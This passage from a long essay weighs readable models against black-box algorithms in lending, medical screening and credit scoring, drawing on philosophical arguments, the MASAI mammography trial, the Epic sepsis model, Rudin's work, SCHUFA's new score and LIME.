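*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) questions the comparison with drugs. Many algorithms change as they receive new data, while aspirin works the same way every year. People also decide how an algorithm works, whereas aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature.

The comparison is weaker still for loans. A doctor and a patient both want the correct diagnosis. But a bank that refuses someone who would have repaid loses only its profit on one loan, while the applicant may lose a home or a business. A scorecard can therefore be accurate enough for the bank and still refuse too many people who would have repaid.

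Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general position called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Test scores are only part of the evidence that a process is reliable. Buijsman's example is a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because expert knowledge suggests that facial structure is no guide to criminality.

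Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot do better. If a second algorithm produces a heat map of the parts of an image that led a black box to its diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, and explaining the second algorithm would take a third. This is a good objection to trusting an explanation merely because it looks convincing. But the regress stops as soon as someone can test whether the heat map describes the black box correctly. Reliabilists have no reason to object to such a test, since they already accept testing as grounds for trusting the black box itself. A readable model avoids the regress because anyone with a calculator can check the applicant's 28.9%. Véliz and colleagues also point to a passage in which Durán and Jongsma themselves call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

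Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. As Véliz and colleagues put it, an algorithm may justify a doctor in believing that a patient has cancer without justifying chemotherapy. Similarly, the bank may be justified in believing that about 29 in 100 such applicants default, but it needs further reasons to refuse them all. Véliz and colleagues add that belief and action are not always easy to separate. If a black box recommends chemotherapy, the recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can find out what it was.

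Maya Krishnan's 2020 article "Against Interpretability" argues, as Buijsman presents it, that people want interpretability in order to be justified in relying on an output, to detect discrimination, or to settle a disagreement between a person and a model. Krishnan thinks they can do each of these without it, because reliability justifies reliance, statistics on outcomes reveal discrimination, and a list of the features the model used helps with disagreements.

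Krishnan is right about discrimination, at least against groups. It is the bank's records, rather than the scorecard's four numbers, that show how often the bank refuses people from an ethnic minority. But the list of purposes is too short, because neither reliability nor group statistics help an applicant show that the bank made a mistake in a particular case. Buijsman also doubts the remedy for disagreements, because in experiments people decided little or no better when told which features had mattered most.

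Another common complaint is that critics of AI apply a double standard. John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that human decisions are opaque too, because nobody can describe what happened in a judge's brain and people often make up their reasons afterwards. In their view, it is unfair to demand an account of a machine's inner workings when we let humans explain their decisions by citing beliefs and aims.

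This is a fair reply to anyone who wants the bank to explain every number in a neural network. But it supports treating AI systems and people equally, and a loan officer who refuses an applicant has to give reasons. Buijsman points out that even an imperfect human explanation gives other people something to judge. If the officer cites two missed payments, the applicant can ask why someone else with two missed payments got a loan.

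### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing statistical tools with human experts long before machine learning became common. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula that combined a few recorded facts. The predictions were about outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

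William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and experts in 2000, using 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in only 6% to 16%. There was little difference in the rest. More experience did not help the experts much, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. One likely reason is that a formula gives the same fact, such as a missed payment, the same weight every time.

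These findings are a strong argument against letting a loan officer's hunch override the scorecard. They are a much weaker argument for using black boxes, because most of the formulas were simple. A bank that uses a simple formula can get the same accuracy and still explain its decisions.

Meehl also described a famous exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. A person can spot such cases only by knowing roughly what the formula takes into account. A loan officer who knows the scorecard's three features can tell that they don't cover the applicant's month in hospital, which may be why a payment was late. If the model is a black box that uses hundreds of features, the officer can't tell whether its prediction already accounts for the hospital stay.

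### Arguments that accuracy is not enough

Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People have an interest in presenting their case, navigating a system of rules to reach their goals, and holding somebody to account for mistakes and unfairness. They can do none of this without knowing the rules and how an institution applied them. The institution therefore owes them this information, even if its decisions would be just as accurate without it.

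The dispute is about how much information people need. Buijsman considers proposals that institutions publish a system's aims, its error rates and biases, and how well human oversight of it works. With this information, the applicant could protest against the scorecard as a whole, but could not discover that it had counted somebody else's missed payment. Vredenburgh's argument therefore still applies to single decisions.

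But if the bank can only give explanations by using a less accurate model, it will refuse some people who would have repaid, and they will lose loans so that everyone can argue with the bank. How much weight self-advocacy deserves depends on what people can do with an explanation. A loan applicant can use one to correct a record or pay off a debt, but a woman whose mammogram looks suspicious can do little with one, since a biopsy will show whether she has cancer. She would presumably prefer a more accurate reading.

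Seth Lazar argues that AI decisions would have to be explained even if their results were perfect. Those who use AI systems to make decisions about others gain power over them, and in a democracy power has to be exercised legitimately as well as to good effect. A dictator who always decided wisely would still lack legitimacy. People need explanations to check that those with power over them use it properly.

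The disputed premise is that this applies to anyone who runs such a system. It fits a court or a benefits office well, but a bank can reply that an unhappy applicant is free to try another bank. That is reasonable if other banks assess people differently. If they all buy their scores from the same credit agency, trying another bank won't help the applicant, and the agency has considerable power.

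Buijsman's own argument is aimed at people who care only about results:

1. What matters is how good the final decisions are, and a model's accuracy is only one influence on that.
2. People usually stand between the output and the decision. They may ignore a good output or follow a bad one, and they have to find and correct mistakes later.
3. They do these things better when they know why the model gave its output.
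4. Anyone who cares about results therefore has a reason to want explanations.

The second step has good support. In one of the experiments Buijsman cites, recruiters chose worse with the help of a more accurate system, apparently because they made less effort. The third step is much less secure. Buijsman admits that the usual explanation methods have barely improved people's decisions, and replies that they failed because they did not make the models understandable. That may be so, but the argument then supports a kind of explanation that is rarely available today. Buijsman also concedes that if a black box still leads to better results, the argument gives no reason to reject it. In practice, this means testing how well people decide with the model's help, since the model's accuracy alone does not show this.

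Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of decisions in mind. London writes about diagnosis, where everyone involved wants the same thing and further tests often follow. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest for decisions that give or deny people something, where their interests conflict with the institution's. A loan refusal is clearly of the second kind, and the accuracy of the bank's model is a poor substitute for giving the applicant reasons.

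### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Buijsman proposes that organisations must be able to explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the model that supported it. This is possible if the model does not produce a draft of the decision. One example is a sepsis tool that suggests which tests would make a doctor less uncertain, without estimating whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis entirely from the test results. Another is a health insurer's model that approves clear claims automatically and sends the others to employees, who assess them without AI. Every rejection then comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

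The bank could copy the insurer. A model would approve everyone with a risk of at most 20%, and a loan officer who does not see the score would assess everyone else. Even if the model were a black box, the officer could tell the applicant why the bank refused.

But the officer would know that the model had not approved the file, and might take that as a warning. The applicant could also ask why other people got a loan without a person assessing them, and only the model's workings could explain that. Meehl's and Grove's findings suggest that the loan officer would probably predict defaults less accurately than the model, so the people with the most difficult cases would get the less accurate judgment. The arrangement may still be worthwhile if the officer can get information that the model lacks, for instance by asking the applicant about the missed payments.

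### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with a procedure in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of the two procedures.

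*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not find them and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). That interval narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the test the researchers had set for counting the AI procedure as no worse.

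ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That is more than the trial established, because its results do not rule out that AI made no difference to interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. There is better evidence that screening itself improved. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and in both groups it correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, but also that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

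MASAI is good evidence for London's view. Nobody had to explain how the system arrived at its scores, and the women were no worse off by the trial's main measure. The trial also meets Buijsman's demand, because the researchers tested radiologists and AI working together. At least one radiologist read each mammogram and could independently judge the areas the system had marked, so the trial does not show that the system would do as well by itself.

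It also covered only one country, one type of mammography device and one AI system, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a larger trial at 30 sites in November 2026.

### A sepsis warning in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that continually scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays.

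The usual measure for such models is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, but the 2021 study found 0.63. At the standard alert setting, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024).

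Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by picking up on suspicions doctors already had.

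Outsiders exposed the failure by testing the model, without needing an explanation of it. But the model was a logistic regression, like the scorecard, and was a black box mainly because it was proprietary. If its list of features had been published, anyone who read it could have asked about the antibiotics before any hospital switched the model on.

Later tests of the same model produced very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so in at least one setting the model did worse than guessing. Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first.

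*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version in all four. So the less readable model was the better one, as London would expect. Even so, when each hospital's alert threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many cases or raise far too many alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

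### What a test has to cover

Hospitals that bought the first sepsis model could have defended it by saying that tests had shown it was accurate. That defence works only if the tests cover the people the model is used on, which is especially difficult for a bank. If it has refused everyone above 20% for years, it has no recent records of how borrowers at 28.9% behave, and the scorecard's figure for the applicant is an extrapolation from safer borrowers. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. That costs money, but without it the bank has little evidence that the scorecard is accurate for them.

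Tests also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has learned to predict severe cancers in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may keep predicting them, and some patients may have unnecessary operations. This is hard to notice, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like a patient who has been cured. The model can also change. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian comparison, found that this version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and the newer version 2.1 to 93.5%. That is probably an improvement, but it also changes which mammograms two radiologists would read, and MASAI did not test the effect of that change.

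A good average can hide poor results for a particular group. MASAI collected no information on ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the AI worked equally well for all ethnic groups. Wong and colleagues compared groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those explained by the groups' different rates of sepsis. Such comparisons are imprecise when groups are small, and one of the four health systems had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. If a model catches 18 of 30 cases, or 60%, its true rate for such patients could plausibly be from about 42% to 78%.

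Finally, a single accuracy figure treats all errors alike. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays in the 2021 study, so a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93% of them without detecting any sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. If radiologists read only the examinations that an AI system rated high-risk, they would have about 70% less to read but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening now finds. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm from those missed cancers and on how the radiologists would use the time saved.

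For a bank, the costs of errors determine the limit. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a good loan earns, the limit should be 20%, because one default cancels the profit on four good loans. If we also count the borrower's benefit, and a repaid loan is worth as much to the borrower as to the bank, one default cancels the benefit of only two good loans. The limit then rises to 33.3%, and the applicant gets the loan. (Defaulting also harms the borrower, which would lower the limit again.) The scorecard is equally accurate in both cases. Someone has to decide whose gains and losses count, and a test of accuracy cannot justify that decision to the applicant.

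### Outputs that can be checked independently

Some outputs can be checked directly, so they need neither an explanation nor a record of accuracy. If a computer outputs that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the computer used a clever method or guessed, or whether it was wrong the last thousand times. A program can likewise check formal proofs, such as the ones found with AI in autumn 2026, before anyone relies on the theorems.

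Few decisions about people are like this, and often only one of the two possible results can be checked. A biopsy shows whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram has cancer, but a woman whose mammogram looks clear goes home, and an error may not come to light for two years. Similarly, a nurse can examine a patient after a sepsis alert, but patients without an alert may get no extra attention. Testing therefore has to concentrate on the outputs that nobody follows up, which is why MASAI counted interval cancers.

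Loan refusals are particularly hard to check, since nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Even an approved loan does not show whether the estimated risk was correct, since a borrower with a true default risk of 50% may well repay. And people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether 20% is a fair limit on that risk.

Decisions that apply a fixed rule to known facts are the main exception. If the law grants a benefit to everyone over 66 with an income below a certain amount, a clerk can check an AI system's answer against the rule and the person's documents. The rule then provides the reasons for the decision, and it hardly matters how the system reached its answer.

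## Choosing between a readable model and a black box

With a readable model, anyone can check how the model got its result, though not whether the bank was right to refuse the applicant. The bank first has to choose a reference applicant for comparison. Suppose that person has no missed payments, a debt-to-income ratio of 30% and 5 years at the same address. Their log-odds are −4.0 + 1.2 − 0.5 = −3.3, a risk of 3.6%. The refused applicant's log-odds are −0.9, which is 2.4 higher.

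| Feature | Applicant | Reference | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | 30% | 15 × 0.04 = 0.6 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.4 |

The parts add up to the whole difference from the reference applicant, so the bank can truthfully give missed payments as the first reason, debt as the second and a short time at the address as the third. Lenders often send these as *reason codes*, standard phrases that each stand for one feature. Choosing a different reference applicant would change the parts, as seen earlier with the two methods that American regulators accept.

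The parts add up exactly only in log-odds. A missed payment always adds 0.7 to the log-odds, but the resulting change in risk depends on the starting point. It would raise the reference applicant's risk from 3.6% to 6.9%, while the applicant's second missed payment raised theirs from 16.8% to 28.9%. A letter claiming that missed payments make up 58% of the applicant's risk would therefore be wrong, even though they account for 1.4 of the 2.4 difference in log-odds between the two applicants.

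The formula also shows why the applicant would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment or a debt ratio of 32%. The 20% risk cutoff corresponds to log-odds of −1.39, and the applicant's total is 0.49 above that. One fewer missed payment would lower the total by 0.7, and a debt ratio of 32% would lower it by 0.52.

### Three richer kinds of readable model

The scorecard rigidly assumes that the tenth year at an address matters as much as the first, and that debt matters equally whether or not someone has missed payments. Other readable models drop one or both of these assumptions.

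A bank's *decision tree* might ask whether the applicant has missed at least two payments and, if so, whether the debt ratio is above 40%. If both answers are yes, the bank refuses, and those two answers are the explanation. Older methods build a tree one question at a time and never reconsider, so they may use 200 conditions where five would do as well, as Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out. Newer ones search for a *sparse* tree, the one that minimises

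share of past cases misclassified + λ × size of the tree

With λ = 0.01, the tree gains a condition only if that condition corrects at least 1% of the cases, or 100 loans out of 10,000. There are far too many possible trees to try each one, so the search uses theorems that rule out whole families of trees at once.

Rudin's main example is a *rule list*, a decision tree that stops at the first "yes". A program found the list in under a minute from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

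An *integer risk score* gives whole points for simple facts. Rudin describes one that uses five such facts to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Somebody released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests. A printed table converts 2 points into a risk of 73.1%. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so this is logistic regression that people can do in their heads. Rounding an existing formula to whole numbers rarely works well. The scorecard's 0.7, 0.04 and 0.1 would become 1, 0 and 0, and the debt ratio would no longer count. The program that builds the risk score therefore searches among whole numbers from −10 to 10, with a penalty for every feature it uses.

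An *additive model* replaces each of the scorecard's weights with a curve:

log-odds = b + g₁(missed payments) + g₂(debt ratio) + g₃(years at address)

The scorecard is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines. In the general model, the third curve could fall steeply for three years and then level off. A penalty for sharp bends keeps the curves from fitting noise in the data. The reasons are as easy to read off as before, by subtracting each curve's height at the reference applicant's value from its height at the applicant's value. Many versions add terms for pairs of features, such as g₁₂(missed payments, debt ratio), so that a high debt ratio can count for more if the applicant has also missed payments.

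### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it would be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and people can't tell whether the explanation they received is wrong.

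People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries contains at least one error 73% of the time, and a form with three entries only 3% of the time. Such an error could put someone else's missed payment on an applicant's file. Judges have to combine a COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know the score leaves this out.

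Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must give up accuracy to gain these advantages, at least for tables whose features already mean something. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions by more than that. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in accuracy between the readable models and the black boxes.

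Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. If many models are about equally accurate on the data, at least one of them is probably simple. The argument is plausible for loans, because repayment depends partly on events that no bank has on record, so many different formulas predict it about equally well. It is also consistent with the COMPAS data, on which more than two million small trees came close to the best one. It is much less plausible for handwritten digits, where the correct label is rarely in doubt and few simple formulas come close to the best network. The argument doesn't prove that a simple model exists, and a bank can always enlarge the set of acceptable models by tolerating more errors. A readable model chosen from a large set is also still subject to predictive multiplicity.

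Rudin bases two legal proposals on these arguments. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since it requires only a comparison that a careful developer would make anyway.

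Critics have replied that the trade-off is sometimes real. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that complex models can be better, though not always, when the pattern is complicated and there are enough data to learn it. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose, whereas many now have language models built into their work and can't replace them with decision trees. These organisations may need a language model to draft letters or read files, but they don't have to let it make the decision. Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and a readable network of probabilities, written by experts, to draw the conclusion. A bank could likewise use a language model to find the missed payments in a bank statement and pass the number to the scorecard. The weak point is the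 handover, which Leonelli treats as unsolved, because the language model may misread the statement.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy.

### What readability costs in accuracy

For tables of data, such as a bank's loan records, the most accurate models in 2026 are *pretrained tabular models*. A developer trains one large neural network on many artificial tables. The bank then gives the network its past loans and a new applicant's details, and the network outputs a risk without being fitted to the bank's data. There is no formula specific to the bank, so there is no number like the 0.7 to look up.

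*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, compares methods by what it calls improvability:

improvability = (error − error of the best method) / error

For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own pretrained model, gives an average improvability of 7.0% for the standard version and 4.8% for a slower one. Carefully tuned *boosted trees*, which add up the outputs of many small trees and were previously the usual choice, average 16% to 17%. If the best method has an AUC of 0.80 on a dataset, an improvability of 7.0% corresponds to an AUC of 0.785, and 16.4% corresponds to 0.761. The measure exaggerates small gaps on nearly solved problems, though, because an AUC of 0.997 counts as 33% when the best is 0.998.

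Prior Labs' tables contain no readable model, but other studies compare readable models with black boxes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model with pair terms on 300 datasets. The model finished in the top third of about 30 methods, roughly level with good boosted trees. The paper also mentions a smaller study by Kruschel and colleagues, in which additive models performed about as well as five kinds of black box on 20 datasets. Prior Labs reports that its pretrained model, TabPFN-3.5, ranks first on the same 300 datasets used in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. So additive models now perform about as well as boosted trees, while pretrained models outperform both. However, the additive model in *Rethinking GA2Ms* did worse without its pair terms, which are the hardest part of the model to read.

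Older comparisons with neural networks were closer. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model, on a total of 430 datasets, and found no consistent winner. Networks tended to do better with more data and more features. But most networks of reported depth had only one hidden layer, and half of the datasets of known size had 1,400 cases or fewer, so the review is weak evidence about today's best networks and about datasets as large as a big bank's records.

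The choice among readable models seems to matter less for a bank. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, a modern additive model was clearly among the best. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, it was only slightly ahead, and most of the others, including logistic regression, were hard to tell apart. Sparse trees were about as accurate as ordinary ones and much smaller, but took longer to compute. A bank that wants a readable model can therefore usually pick the one its staff and customers find easiest to follow.

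Average rankings are also a poor guide to a model's accuracy on people unlike those in the records. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut whole regions out of 40 datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing parts. Their additive model lost less accuracy than a leading boosted-tree method. A bank that has never lent to anyone above 20% is in a similar position, although these datasets involved predicting quantities, and an algorithm had searched for difficult regions to remove. Pretrained models have a related weakness. On datasets where the test cases come later than the training cases, as a bank's applicants always do, Prior Labs found that ordinary tuned neural networks were still ahead, partly because many of those datasets are large.

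For images and text, black boxes have a much clearer lead. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep neural networks as generally the best models where data are plentiful. To make such networks more readable, Rudin helped develop a version that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts stored from its training images. It identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by adding up how similar the head, throat and feathers are to the stored examples. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But they still measure similarity using features they learned for themselves, so a person can see which two throats a network matched but not why it counted them as similar.

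A bank can fit a scorecard, an additive model and a black box to its own loans and compare them on the most recent year, instead of relying on averages over other people's data. If the black box gets one more applicant in 100 right, the bank has to decide whether that gain justifies refusing people for reasons it cannot read from the model. Even if the bank rejects the black box, it can use the comparison to see how much accuracy the readable model is missing. The black box may also help the bank improve the readable model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), for example, uses pretrained models to choose which pairs of features an additive model should include.

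### A false rule about asthma

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a readable set of rules learned from the same data included the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, which surprised the doctors.

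Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used a rule treating asthma as a sign of low risk to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their death rate. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients.

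Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model with terms for pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried. The asthma rule appeared again, this time as a separate term that doctors could set to zero without changing the rest of the model. Leaving asthma out of the data would have been riskier, because the model could have attributed part of the pattern to other features that often go with asthma.

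An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, since the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Removing the rule might even have made the model appear slightly less accurate. A bank could make the same mistake if it had always given payment holidays to borrowers who lost their jobs, because its records would make job loss look harmless.

Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma still had to look at the readable rule and object to it. A model that classifies images may have no such rule. Rudin mentions a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of them, which indicates the type of machine and nothing about the patient's lungs. The researchers noticed this, but the network had no single term they could set to zero to correct it.

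### SCHUFA's new score

Germany has been trying out a readable credit score nationwide since March 2026. SCHUFA, the credit agency that lost the European court case about automated decisions, holds data on about 68 million people. Its old method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* The new score runs from 100 to 999 and, according to SCHUFA, is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. Companies and consumers now see the same number. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, notes that people can calculate it themselves.

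SCHUFA reduced the number of criteria in its credit score from 250 to twelve. They include how long someone has lived at their address, the age of their oldest credit card and how often companies have enquired about them. PwC Legal reports that enquiries within 28 days count as one, so that people can compare offers without losing points each time. SCHUFA calls the result the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. Its description gives no accuracy figure, so readers cannot tell from it whether using fewer criteria made the predictions worse.

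Publishing the points did not satisfy everyone. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints that reached advice centres between March and May. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts was upset to score only 695. Others had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" although their finances had not changed, and when they asked why, they got only general remarks about the method. The advice centres had selected striking cases, so these don't show how common such problems are. But a published formula shows only how today's points add up, and these people also wanted to know why the rules had changed and why the new ones were reasonable.

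The complaints also show that a consumer who finds an error may still have trouble getting it corrected. One consumer believed that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his address. SCHUFA offered to correct the entry only if he paid for an official certificate, and did not tell him where it had got the date.

### Readable features that stand in for others

According to Biallo, a German personal finance site, SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name do not enter the score. But how long someone has held a credit card carries information about their age, since nobody aged 22 can have held one for 15 years. A feature that carries information about another is called a *proxy*. One 22-year-old complained to an advice centre about this, saying that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of young people as risks.

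The bank's scorecard has the same problem, even though its formula doesn't include age. Suppose a 60-year-old has lived at one address for 30 years and a 22-year-old moved out of home two years ago. The difference of 28 years changes the log-odds by 2.8, as much as four missed payments. An additive model whose curve for time at an address levels off after a few years would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

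Because the model is readable, anyone can do this calculation and dispute it. Readability doesn't settle whether the bank may use the feature. Rudin mentions a 1928 points system for predicting parole violations that explicitly counted being a "recent immigrant" against people.

Proxies also raise doubts about Rudin's answer to the worry that people will game a published score. Rudin argues that a well-designed score can't be gamed, since improving it should mean becoming more creditworthy. That holds for paying off debt but is doubtful for staying at the same address. According to vzbv, some people already feel pressure not to switch to cheaper providers for fear of losing points.

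### Too many parts to follow

A model made entirely of readable parts can still be too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once. An additive model with three features has three curves and at most three pair terms. With 50 features, it has 50 curves and up to 1,225 pair terms, and someone would have to inspect each pair term as a surface or a contour map.

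How serious this is depends on who needs the explanation. In a balanced tree with 200 endpoints, reaching any one of them takes about eight questions, so the applicant would still get a short explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree contains something like the asthma rule has to check all 200.

The individual parts can be hard to read as well. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pair terms in popular additive models are so irregular that practitioners cannot sensibly interpret them or compare them with what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative limits each pair to one smooth hill or hollow. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as the more complicated models that include them. Using fewer of these shapes makes the model easier to inspect but less accurate, so a bank can face the trade-off between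 accuracy and readability even after it has ruled out black boxes.

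## Computing an explanation of a single prediction

A bank that uses a black-box model cannot read the reasons for a refusal from a formula, so somebody has to compute them afterwards. In the three best-known methods, a program feeds the model altered versions of the applicant's file and records how the output changes. The methods use these results in different ways to answer different questions.

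Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a black box that takes only two yes-or-no features and outputs these risks of default:

| | No high debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 5% | 10% |
| Missed payments | 10% | 45% |

The applicant has missed payments and high debt. Either problem alone raises the risk from 5% to 10%, but both together raise it to 45%. The bank still lends only when the risk is at most 20%, so it refuses. A model with four possible inputs is simple enough to understand without help, so we can check each method's answer against the whole model.

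### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A complicated model may behave simply near any one case, much as a curve looks straight close up. LIME therefore approximates the black box around that case:

1. The user describes the case in simple parts that are either present or absent, such as the words in a text. The applicant's parts are "has missed payments" and "has high debt".
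2. A program makes many copies of the case with some of the parts switched off.
3. It runs the black box on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

In symbols, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

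Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = e^(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the black box, x is the original case, z is a copy and D is the distance between x and z. The width σ determines how fast copies lose weight with distance, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple.

The applicant's file has only four versions, and D² is the number of parts switched off. If σ is very large, all four versions count equally, and missed payments and high debt get 20 points each. If σ is 0.66, a version with one part switched off counts a tenth as much as the original, and each feature gets 32 points. As σ shrinks further, each feature's score approaches 35 points, the amount the risk falls if only one of the two problems goes away. The explanation therefore depends on σ, a setting the applicant will probably never hear about.

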